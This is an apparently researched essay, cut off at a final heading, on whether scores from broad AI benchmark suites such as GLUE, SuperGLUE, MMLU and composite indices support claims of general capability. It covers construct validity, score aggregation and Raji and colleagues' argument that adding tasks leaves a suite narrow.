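# Whether broad multitask evaluation suites support claims about general AI capability

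## Broad test suites and the claims drawn from their scores

A broad multitask evaluation suite is a collection of tests that measure how well an AI model handles many kinds of problem. Most of the prominent suites since 2018 test language models. The organisations that run them usually combine the results into one score, which companies, journalists and policymakers use to compare models. Some people treat a high score across many subjects as a sign of general capability, while others think it shows only that the model did well on those subjects.

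### One test item and the vocabulary around it

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) illustrate their test, now known as MMLU, with a high-school mathematics question about three invented units. If four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. The answer is C, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. To score a model, they show it the question, often after a few solved examples, and check which of the letters A to D it rates as the most probable next piece of text. The model gets the point if that letter is C.

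A task is a kind of problem given to a model, such as high-school mathematics in MMLU, and is represented by a set of test items. A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. MMLU's metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing scores 25%. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A suite is a collection of benchmarks or tasks that people run together and usually report together, and an aggregate score is one number computed from the results on its parts. MMLU is both a benchmark, as researchers often call it, and a suite, because it has 57 tasks with separate scores.

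### From single datasets to composite indices

Until the late 2010s, most benchmarks in language research covered one task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces this practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored contests in which competitors used the same training data and a referee scored their predictions. These tests closely resembled the tasks the systems were built to do.

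The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a late and very large example. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and collected 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph, so a system asked what makes precipitation fall should pick out "gravity". Their best model scored 51.0% on F1, which measures word overlap with the human answers, while people scored 86.8%.

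Two years later, researchers had models that learned from large amounts of ordinary text and could then adapt to many tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* to reward systems that did not depend on one task, genre or dataset. It combined nine existing English datasets. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and, in several cases, whether one sentence follows from another. Some datasets had little training data, which gave an advantage to systems that carried over knowledge from elsewhere. The leaderboard ranked systems by their average task score.

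By July 2019, about a year after GLUE's release, the best system had scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks for *SuperGLUE* and added six more from an open call, including question answering. They weighted all eight equally because they had no fair criterion for doing otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that about a year later, scores on SuperGLUE were essentially human-level too.

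MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Systems tested on GLUE typically trained on examples of each task beforehand, whereas the standard MMLU procedure gives a model at most five solved examples. Many researchers take scores under these conditions as stronger evidence of general capability, an assumption that Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues call controversial in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024). The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, averaged 43.9% on MMLU, with subject scores ranging from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy.

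BIG-bench, from 2022, is larger still. Some 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from physics to film recommendations, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). On a scale where human experts should score near 100, the best models of 2022 averaged under 20. GPT-4 later did about as well as the human baseline or better on 17 of the 23 tasks in a hard subset. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), broadened the metrics as well as the tasks. It defines each use case, or scenario, by a task, a domain and a language, and it evaluates models on up to seven metrics, including accuracy, in each core scenario. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, so comparisons between models often used scores from different tests.

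The best-known single scores now come from composite indices. As of June 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combined 41 benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and calls the result a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". Individual tasks have also grown. One of the nine evaluations sets 91 tasks inside simulated business projects that run for several weeks and come with thousands of source files.

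The contents of these indices also change. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests from its index, including MMLU-Pro, a harder descendant of MMLU. The top score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50, as The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...* (2026). It fell because the test had become harder. Readers outside the field see little of this. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place that October with a score of 59, the news site PYMNTS headlined its story *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*.

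### The narrowness objection

Several of these projects began with a complaint about earlier work. The GLUE paper objected that most systems could handle only the task they were designed for. The SuperGLUE paper found GLUE's formats too limited, since they used only single sentences and pairs of sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues thought both suites tested linguistic skill more than overall understanding. The general form of these complaints is the narrowness objection, that results on particular tasks do not show the general ability people claim from them. A system that is very good at finding answers in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example, has shown only that skill. Raji and colleagues reject the natural reply, which is to add tasks. They compare it to adding rooms to a museum in a children's book that promises to hold everything in the world, which cannot fulfil the promise. Saxon and colleagues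 doubt that benchmarks can characterise broader capabilities "even when aggregated".

Whether widening the suites answered the objection depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score, and people who cite suite scores rarely say what that is.

### Four claims that one score might support

A hypothetical model scores 95% on 40 tasks in a 50-task suite and 45% on the other 10, for an average of 85%. Someone who cites that average might be making any of four claims.

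| Claim | Applied to the imaginary model |
|---|---|
| Suite claim | It scored 85% on these items under these conditions. |
| Domain claim | It would also average about 85% over a stated population of tasks, from which the 50 are a sample. |
| Common-ability claim | One underlying ability produces its scores across the 50 tasks. |
| Open-ended claim | It is capable in general, including on unfamiliar tasks that no one has listed. |

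The claim that a model scored 85% on a suite needs the least support, but it does need a record of the test conditions. Liang and colleagues found that changes to prompt details could move the same model's score on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. A reported score is therefore incomplete without the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Leaked test questions do not make the claim false, because a model that memorised the answers still scored 85%, but they matter for any broader conclusion drawn from the score.

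The domain claim first needs a stated task population, meaning the full set of tasks that the claim is about. "Questions from US professional licensing exams" is specific enough, but "language" is not, since nobody could say what belongs in it. The suite then needs good coverage, meaning that its tasks represent that population well. If the 50 tasks were drawn at random from the population, ordinary statistics would apply. With scores as uneven as this model's, the average over the whole population would probably lie between 80% and 90%, and four times as many tasks would halve the width of that range.

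Suite builders almost never choose tasks at random, so they can't rely on the formula. Suppose the ten weak tasks all involve long calculations, and calculation makes up half of the population. The model's true average is then 70%. Adding fifty more tasks of the kind it already does well would double the size of the suite and raise the score to 90%, moving the estimate further from the true average. A cluster of weaknesses like this is plausible, since nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects on MMLU emphasised mathematics or calculation.

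A single model's score cannot support the common-ability claim, because the evidence for it is a pattern across models. Researchers would need results from many models and would look for a common factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. They would then have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as larger models being better at every separate skill. Epoch AI comes close to making the common-ability claim when it describes its index as similar to an IQ test, designed to capture a broad underlying capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one numerical scale. Because the method assumes a single scale, the evidence about the claim is how well the scores fit that scale, not the existence of the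 index.

The open-ended claim is the hardest to support because it has no task population to sample from. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that artificial general intelligence can mean either high performance across diverse tasks or the ability to accumulate and recombine skills. The first meaning is close to a very large domain claim, while the open-ended claim requires the second. To test for that ability, researchers would have to look at how the model handles problems devised after its training, in formats unlike the suite's, and how quickly it learns something new. This evidence would accumulate gradually, and no fixed list of tasks could complete it.

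These claims cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A model could average 85% over a huge population of tasks by using hundreds of unrelated skills, which would make the domain claim true and the common-ability claim false. A single ability, such as skill at multiple-choice questions, could also explain every score in a suite and be of little use outside it.

### Construct validity

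Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They cannot measure intelligence directly, as they can height, so they call it a construct, a theoretical quantity inferred from indicators such as test answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also treats the capabilities of language models as constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Strictly, it describes an interpretation of the scores more than the test itself. The same MMLU scores might be a good measure of exam knowledge and a poor measure of how well a model would do a lawyer's work.

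The content of a test's items can provide evidence of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames this as the question of whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or only a part that is easy to measure. SuperGLUE's selection rules favoured what was easy to measure. They required automatic scoring, existing public training data and a licence that allowed redistribution, and they excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. Those rules are sensible for a public contest, but general understanding of English includes understanding such texts. Items can also measure something outside the construct. An early release of one GLUE task had a flaw that let systems solve it as an easier problem than the one intended, so a high score was misleading. Inspecting the items in these ways is the first step in assessing a claim about a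 domain.

Correlations between scores are another kind of evidence. Models that score higher on one mathematics benchmark should tend to score higher on another, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the example of MATH, a set of competition problems, and FrontierMath, a much harder set. If MATH correlates with FrontierMath no better than with geography trivia, it is hard to claim that either measures mathematical ability rather than general skill at benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, and cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with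 a general capability score. Such benchmarks may mostly measure capability rather than safety.

This evidence complicates the common-ability claim. A single general ability would make all the scores move together, but so would benchmarks that each fail to isolate their own subject, or additional training that raises every score at once.

The remaining kind of evidence is how scores relate to results outside the test, which psychologists call criterion validity. For AI, the main question is usually whether a score predicts how the model will perform in actual use. Saxon and colleagues describe a case where high scores seem not to have predicted this. An Air Canada customer-service chatbot, presumably built on a GPT model, promised a traveller a bereavement discount that did not exist, and a Canadian court held the airline liable. At the time, GPT-3.5 was close to the state of the art on a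 large set of general benchmarks. One failure is weak evidence, though, because models with higher scores could still make fewer such mistakes on average. Only a comparison of many models in real use could settle that.

A few researchers have begun making such comparisons. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes one that tested, across ten models, whether benchmarks built around particular occupations predicted scores on GDPval, a test of practical professional tasks, better than generic benchmarks did. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons. But ten models is a small sample, and GDPval is itself a benchmark, so it is only partly an outside check. The paper also finds that checking how scores relate to each other and checking what they predict lead to different conclusions about the value of economic benchmarks, so researchers with one kind of evidence can't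 assume the other will support the same conclusion.

*One Capability or Many?* cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. The review found that 53.4% of the benchmarks presented some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

### A capable model and a score that shows it

Saxon and colleagues point out that a studious scholar and an answer key would both get 100% on an exam. The score is therefore poor evidence that the scholar knows the subject, even though the scholar does. Similarly, a model can be generally capable without its test score showing that it is.

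How strongly the score supports the second statement depends on how much likelier a capable model is to reach it than one that is not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the imaginary 85% model is generally capable. If a generally capable model would reach 85% nine times in ten, and a model with little beyond exam practice would reach it six times in ten, the score should raise that probability to 60%. If the exam-practised model would reach it only one time in ten, the same score should raise the probability to 90%. The difference comes from how well the suite separates the two kinds of model, and whether extra tasks improve that depends on which tasks they are.

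In MMLU's first results, UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 48.9%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA's developers had tuned it on existing question-answering datasets, while GPT-3 had no such tuning, so the five-point lead is weak evidence that UnifiedQA was the more general system.

Arguments about test suites often confuse whether a model is generally capable with whether its score is good evidence of that. If a critic shows that a suite's tasks were chosen for convenience, the score becomes weaker evidence, but the model may still be capable. A defender may then point to impressive things the model has done elsewhere. The defender may be right about the model, but this is separate evidence and doesn't answer the criticism of the score.

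## The view that a broad suite measures general capability

Researchers who build broad suites, companies that release models and reporters who cover the releases have all described the scores as signs of general capability. Most assert this without giving reasons. A few give reasons, but seldom all in one place. The assertions also differ a lot in strength.

### The stated aims of GLUE and MMLU

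In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues took the general, flexible human understanding of language as their standard and hoped the suite would push researchers towards more unified systems. They expected this because good performance "should require a model to share substantial knowledge" across the nine tasks. If a model can score well only by sharing knowledge, then a high score is evidence that it does. The one alternative they saw was to train a separate model for each task, which GLUE's rules allowed, but they expected this to be uncompetitive because some tasks had little training data.

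That expectation held up. Wang and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that the strongest baseline without multitask training or pretraining (learning from large amounts of ordinary text before any task) scored 63.7. With pretraining, OpenAI's GPT then scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. On one task with about 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to chance, to 86.3% in roughly a year.

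The GLUE team was also careful about scope. They compared their suite with decaNLP, whose designers hoped to turn all of language understanding into question answering, and described GLUE as covering a "circumscribed set of tasks". Raji and colleagues think that presenting these tasks as an evaluation of general language understanding still suggests that success on them is progress towards solving language understanding as a whole. Language researchers did go on to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress. Both descriptions are accurate, since the team made modest claims in the paper but named the suite General Language Understanding Evaluation.

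Hendrycks and colleagues claimed more for MMLU. They wrote that it measures "arbitrary real-world text understanding" because it combines many subjects at several levels of difficulty. They thought a model would have to be well-rounded to succeed on it, with wide knowledge and expert-level problem solving, and they expected the test to last. It has lasted in one sense, since *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists eight releases between August 2025 and March 2026 whose developers still reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

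"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" (2020) was also meant to find a model's blind spots, which does not require any claim about general capability. A reader who wants to know where GPT-3 is weak can ignore the average and look at the 57 separate scores, which showed near-chance performance on some questions of law and morality. Breadth is clearly good for finding weaknesses, but it is disputed whether the average also lets someone infer general strength.

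### Microsoft's milestone

On 6 January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, above the human score of 89.8. A combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3. The company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

The single model led the human score by only 0.1 points, which is worth roughly one question. One of SuperGLUE's eight tasks has only 146 test questions, so one more correct answer there raises the overall average by almost 0.09 points. The milestone claim depends on whether the eight tasks represent a broader capability, and not so much on the lead, because a model slightly below the human score would have been about as impressive.

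Microsoft was more cautious on that point than the phrase suggests. It conceded in the next sentence of the announcement that DeBERTa was "by no means" at human level in understanding language. The company explained that people can use what they learned on several tasks to solve a new one with little or no demonstration, and it presented this ability as something for DeBERTa's developers to work towards. So Microsoft made a suite claim, described it as a step towards the open-ended claim, and named the evidence it lacked for the latter. The technology site HotHardware, in *Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark*, adopted the phrase as its verdict on what the result meant for the future of AI.

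### Score tables in release announcements

Companies now do the same with longer lists of benchmarks. Google's table for Gemini 3 covered 19, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, covered 15, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Anthropic called the model "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That claim is careful because it is limited to the tested benchmarks. In the same passage, however, Anthropic also credited the model with exceptional performance in software engineering, vision, scientific research and "many other areas", and a reader can't tell whether the tests covered all of these areas.

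Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by reporting that the models formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This evidence comes from outside any suite, and it probably supports the open-ended claim about general capability better than another row of scores would. The scores are strong and slightly uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 led a coding benchmark with 69.9%, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a test of business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calling the model "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "jagged AGI".

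The most thorough study of such announcements is *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). It recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in a single release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. Developers also reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had fully or partly created.

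Developers also disagreed about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI listed it first under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". If developers can present the same programming score as evidence of coding, reasoning or intelligence, the labels in a score table are weak evidence that the table covers many different abilities.

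Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely as narrative devices. Their data support the weaker conclusion that announcements are hard to compare. Some of the fragmentation arises because the releases include image, audio and video models, which need different tests. They also looked at only one year and left out the technical documents in which companies often report more results. Still, a table of fifteen or twenty benchmarks in an announcement is a suite chosen by a developer who could see the scores first.

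One remedy is to trust only the benchmarks that several companies report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks that at least two of five recent release reports cited, on the assumption that they are "load-bearing evidence of capability". This protects against a developer picking one flattering test, but a popular test can still be flawed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. More than 60% of the test's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that estimate.

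### What the general-knowledge tests contain

Baack and colleagues call tests of knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines "general knowledge application". These tests look more like direct evidence of general capability than any others in an announcement, and 74.5% of the announcements featured at least one of the top five. The researchers closely read the papers behind five of the tests, leaving out a translated version of MMLU. The shares in the last column come from their subject counts.

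| Test | What its creators set out to do | Questions in science, mathematics and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Help researchers study how to check answers that are hard to verify | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test knowledge at the frontier of academic subjects | 82%, including medicine |
| MMMU | Test college-level knowledge with text and images | 49%, or 66% with medicine |
| MMLU-Pro | Make MMLU depend more on reasoning | 48% |
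| MMLU | Measure knowledge across many subjects | 33% |

The claim that the tests mostly cover science and mathematics is right for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, about half right for MMMU and MMLU-Pro, and wrong for MMLU. Mathematics alone makes up 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The word "general" therefore covers a narrower range of subjects in the newer tests than it did in 2020.

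All five benchmark teams distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. For MMLU-Pro and MMMU, Baack and colleagues had to infer the meaning from the error analyses, which classify an error as a reasoning error when the model recalls the right facts but draws a wrong inference. The GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam teams tried to ensure difficulty by writing questions that nobody could answer with a web search. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with hard reasoning. A question about an obscure enzyme can be unsearchable and still require no inference. A model might also have seen similar questions in training and be able to answer from memory.

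Part of the vagueness of "general capability" has been traced to an interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). MMMU and MMLU-Pro cite a framework by Morris and colleagues that defines "Expert AGI" as a system matching at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A test with many subjects seems to fit that definition well, but Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, and a fixed set of questions doesn't measure it. Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score on its test would not by itself suggest AGI. GPQA Diamond is the oddest case, because it was meant as research material but has become the benchmark Western developers feature most widely.

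### The argument from breadth

Companies that publish score tables rarely argue that the tables measure general capability, but one can assemble an argument for this from remarks by people who build and use the suites. On this argument, each benchmark has quirks, but they cancel out across many benchmarks. One model now does all the tasks without separate training for each, and its scores on different tasks tend to agree. Exams for people also sample a few questions from a large subject, and people accept the results. A rough overall number is also useful, and nobody has a better one. Someone who accepts these points has good reason to think that a high average usually comes from general capability.

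The argument depends most on the premise that a single model takes every test. Otherwise, a company could earn a high average with a bundle of narrow programs, each trained for its own test.

### Quirks that cancel across many tasks

Suppose a model's score on each task equals its general level plus the effect of that task's quirks, such as ambiguous wording or mistakes in the answer key. If these effects are unrelated across tasks and typically move a score by 15 points, averaging 50 tasks cuts their effect to about 2 points (15 divided by the square root of 50).

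One of GLUE's nine tasks consists of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. For a long time, many teams submitted the most common answer for every puzzle, which was right 65% of the time. Then several groups found a rule of thumb for generating extra training data, and accuracy reached 90.4%. A jump of 25 points on one task adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average, which is more than the 1.3 points by which the best system led the human estimate in July 2019. In a suite of 57 equally weighted tasks, the same jump would add only 0.4 points, so breadth does reduce the effect of a single task on the average.

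The objection is that tasks in the same suite share quirks, and adding more tasks doesn't average these out. For example, all of MMLU's questions are multiple-choice and text-only, so a model that is good at eliminating wrong options gains on every subject. If *s* is the typical error from shared quirks, *q* the typical error from quirks specific to each task, and *n* the number of tasks, the typical error of the average score is √(*s*² + *q*²/*n*). If *s* is 10 points and *q* is 11, the typical error is about 15 points on one task, 10.1 on 50 tasks and 10.0 on 500.

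Suite builders can reply that they now mix formats and take other precautions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out systems that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, partly because the capability estimates for those systems would be unrepresentative. This is sensible, but it means the Epoch AI researchers didn't trust averaging alone to solve the problem. Mixed formats do shrink *s*, but nobody can tell by how much from the average itself.

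If the premise is sound, it supports the domain claim for tasks like those in the suite. It does not support the common-ability claim, because averaging would work just as well if the skills were unrelated.

### One model without separate training

Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the task-by-task training that GLUE systems had relied on because they wanted models to learn as people do, mainly by reading. They pointed out that fewer than 5,000 questions from the US multistate bar exam were available, while one legal encyclopaedia has 164 volumes, so nobody could plausibly learn the law from practice tests.

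"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU, also tested whether extra training could raise a model's law score. RoBERTa, which is older and much smaller than GPT-3, reached 32.8% after training on about 2,000 extra law questions, and 36.1% when it was also trained on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases. Guessing gives 25%. To look for signs that GPT-3 had memorised the test, the paper checked whether it scored higher on subjects whose questions were more predictable to it. It scored somewhat lower on them. In 2020, a good MMLU score looked hard to get through targeted practice, although one failed attempt with a small model is limited evidence.

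However, developers may have moved the separate training to an earlier stage. According to Epoch AI's essay on benchmark scores, they invest heavily in specialised data, including simulated environments in which a model practises the work of a particular industry. Such a model needs no extra training at test time because it has already been trained for that work. If so, one model's ability to do every task reflects the developer's choice to combine specialised training in a single model, and is weaker evidence about how the model's abilities relate to each other.

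Defenders can point to models that did well on tasks they weren't trained for. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, it scored 64.9% against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Such results support the view much better than another high score on a knowledge test would, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell how unfamiliar the tasks were.

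If models do well on many tasks because they carry knowledge over from one to another, the premise supports the common-ability claim and gives some support to the open-ended one. If developers trained for each area separately, it supports only a domain claim over those areas, though that domain could be enormous. According to the Epoch AI essay, there is probably no limit in principle to covering more areas this way, but developers would probably have to pay for each improvement separately.

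### Scores that agree

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and Epoch AI relies on this correlation for its index, which it calls a "general capability" scale. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, an overall number would make little sense. The correlation is also evidence against the simplest form of the narrowness objection, that each score reflects only skill at that benchmark.

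Epoch AI's essay acknowledges the main difficulty with its own reading, which is that benchmark scores would look about the same in two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

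The reply is that results in the two worlds should differ on tests that developers did not anticipate. The essay suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no model could have seen in training, and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. Secret training data make this difficult too. The Fable 5.2 robot result could support either side. In the deep world, we would expect a large gain on an untrained task. However, GPT-6 Astra scored only 29.8% on RoboDojo while coming within five points of Fable 5.2 on the coding benchmark, and a single ability would not obviously produce such a large gap on one test and such a small gap on the other.

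People usually cite agreement between scores to support the common-ability claim. Taken alone, this agreement supports the weaker claim that a model's results on part of a suite are a fair guide to its results on the rest.

### The comparison with exams for people

On this view, critics of broad suites ask for a completeness that no exam has. A medical licensing exam covers a small fraction of what a doctor needs to know, but people don't reject it for that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues say that testing a model with few or no examples is closer to how people evaluate each other. They also note that each MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people have.

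But exams work for people partly because someone who passes college mathematics can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic, so the examiner doesn't need to check. GPT-3 scored higher on MMLU's college mathematics questions (35.0%) than on its elementary mathematics questions (29.9%). It could complete the mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. It also outscored crowdworkers without special training, who averaged 34.5% on MMLU against its 43.9%. If these scores were a sample of general capability, GPT-3 would have ranked above the crowdworkers, which hardly anyone in 2020 would have accepted.

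Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, so defenders can reply that failures this basic should matter less, but Mollick still used the word "jagged" in November 2026. A better reply is that most people use suites to compare models with other models. Suites can serve that purpose if models' strengths come in roughly the same order, even if that order differs from a human's. MMLU's first results offer slight evidence that they do. GPT-3 and UnifiedQA differed greatly in size and training, but the four broad subject areas came in the same order for both, with social science highest and science and mathematics lowest.

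The comparison with exams therefore gives some support to a domain claim that ranks models. It gives much less support to the inference people most often draw from an exam, that a candidate who passes can also do the easier things the examiner left out.

### A rough number and its alternatives

Some defenders of suites make only a modest claim. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* says that no suite fully captures real-world ability, but that the Artificial Analysis index, which then combined ten evaluations, at least has a broader base than any single benchmark. People who use benchmarks at work tend to take a similar view. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with practitioners in research, product development and policy, who found benchmarks highly useful as standard measures of relative progress and as a first indication of how good a model is. Some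 based decisions on the scores, and in some cases poor results permanently ended a model's development.

The objection is that a rough number can be useful for ranking and still mislead about what people most want to know. By 2019, the best system's average on GLUE's nine tasks had passed the human estimate. Wang and colleagues had also written roughly 1,100 sentence pairs to test particular features of English, such as negation and quantifiers. On these pairs, models scored 0.42 and people 0.80, on a scale where uninformed guessing scores 0. Although the average was good evidence of which system was ahead, it was bad evidence that any of them understood English as well as people do.

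A defender can fairly answer that the GLUE paper reported those diagnostic results alongside the average, so readers could correct the impression. The alternatives to a rough number also cost money. Running the Artificial Analysis index on Fable 5 cost $9,940, and a company testing several models on its own work would also have to write the tests. A company that only needs a shortlist would find it hard to do better than an index someone else has paid for.

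If there is no better measure, people have a reason to use the number, but the common-ability and open-ended claims are no more likely to be true, because the best available measure can still be a poor one. To use the number, a buyer needs only the suite claim and some expectation that the ranking will roughly hold for their own tasks. Even then, whether a higher score is worth paying for depends on what the buyer wants the model to do. For example, Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index, 5.7% more than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8, at twice the price.

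## The objection that adding tasks leaves a suite narrow

Raji and colleagues argue that adding tasks does not bring a broad suite closer to measuring general capability, though people who use suites for that purpose usually assume it does. They compare such suites to the museum in *Grover and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum*, a 1974 Sesame Street storybook. Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything and walks through a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room of things you find on a wall. Then he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Building another wing would not fix this museum, and Raji and colleagues think the same of benchmarks presented as tests of general ability, for which they write that the solution is "not to add more rooms".

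Raji and colleagues studied ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision research for years, and GLUE, together with its successor SuperGLUE. GLUE matters more here because it was already a suite, and its builders had combined nine datasets to try to answer the narrowness objection. Raji and colleagues considered only claims to general vision or general language understanding, not artificial general intelligence. They also think benchmarks are useful for concrete tasks with a clear scope, such as speech recognition.

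### Two arguments in numbered premises

Raji and colleagues combine two arguments, and either could be right without the other. One can call the first the finiteness argument:

1. A general ability, such as understanding language, applies to an open-ended range of situations.
2. A benchmark contains a finite number of items, which particular people chose at a particular time.
3. No finite set of items can stand for an open-ended range of situations.
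4. A suite with more tasks is still a finite set of items.
5. Therefore no suite, however large, measures a general ability.

Raji and colleagues state the objection most clearly in a 2020 workshop version of the paper, where they write that these benchmarks, "regardless of scale", are closed and finite, while the contexts people apply them to are open and infinite.

The other is the convenience argument:

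1. Test scores support a claim about an ability only if the test's builders chose the items systematically, or with a theory of what the ability consists of.
2. The builders of general benchmarks chose tasks that were easy for them to get.
3. Therefore the scores do not support claims about the ability.
4. Adding more tasks that are easy to get does not change this.

If the finiteness argument is sound, no suite can support claims about general AI capability, whereas the convenience argument alone would still allow a suite with better-chosen tasks to do so.

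### How GLUE and SuperGLUE got their tasks

According to Raji and colleagues, GLUE's tasks came from about 30 proposals by fellow language researchers, which the GLUE team filtered mainly by licensing, complexity of format and whether current systems still had room to improve. This account fits SuperGLUE better than GLUE. The words they quote about filtering come from the SuperGLUE paper, in which Wang and colleagues describe a public call that brought in about 30 proposals. After the practical filtering, they tested a BERT model and people on the remaining candidates, and dropped tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for the model.

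The GLUE paper gives a simpler explanation, which is that Wang and colleagues used existing datasets because researchers had "implicitly agreed upon" them as challenging and interesting. The mix-up does little harm to the convenience argument, since neither team started from a list of what understanding English involves. SuperGLUE's filter may even make the problem worse, because tasks on which BERT does badly are good for measuring progress beyond BERT but are an unrepresentative sample of English.

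The GLUE team did look for a range of genres, difficulties and amounts of training data. They rejected much of the task list of an earlier suite, SentEval, because many of its tasks concerned sentiment and others were nearly solved. The tasks they chose vary less in form, since all nine give the model either one sentence or a pair. In four of them, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The team made two of these four by converting SQuAD's questions and a set of pronoun puzzles into that format.

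Raji and colleagues also object that GLUE does not explore pragmatics (how context changes what a speaker means) or the handling of negation. The point about negation is true only of the nine scored tasks, because GLUE's diagnostic set, the hand-written sentence pairs on which models scored far below people, has separate categories for negation, double negation and negative prefixes. But the diagnostic results didn't count towards the leaderboard average, the number people quoted.

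### Whether a finite test can stand for an open-ended ability

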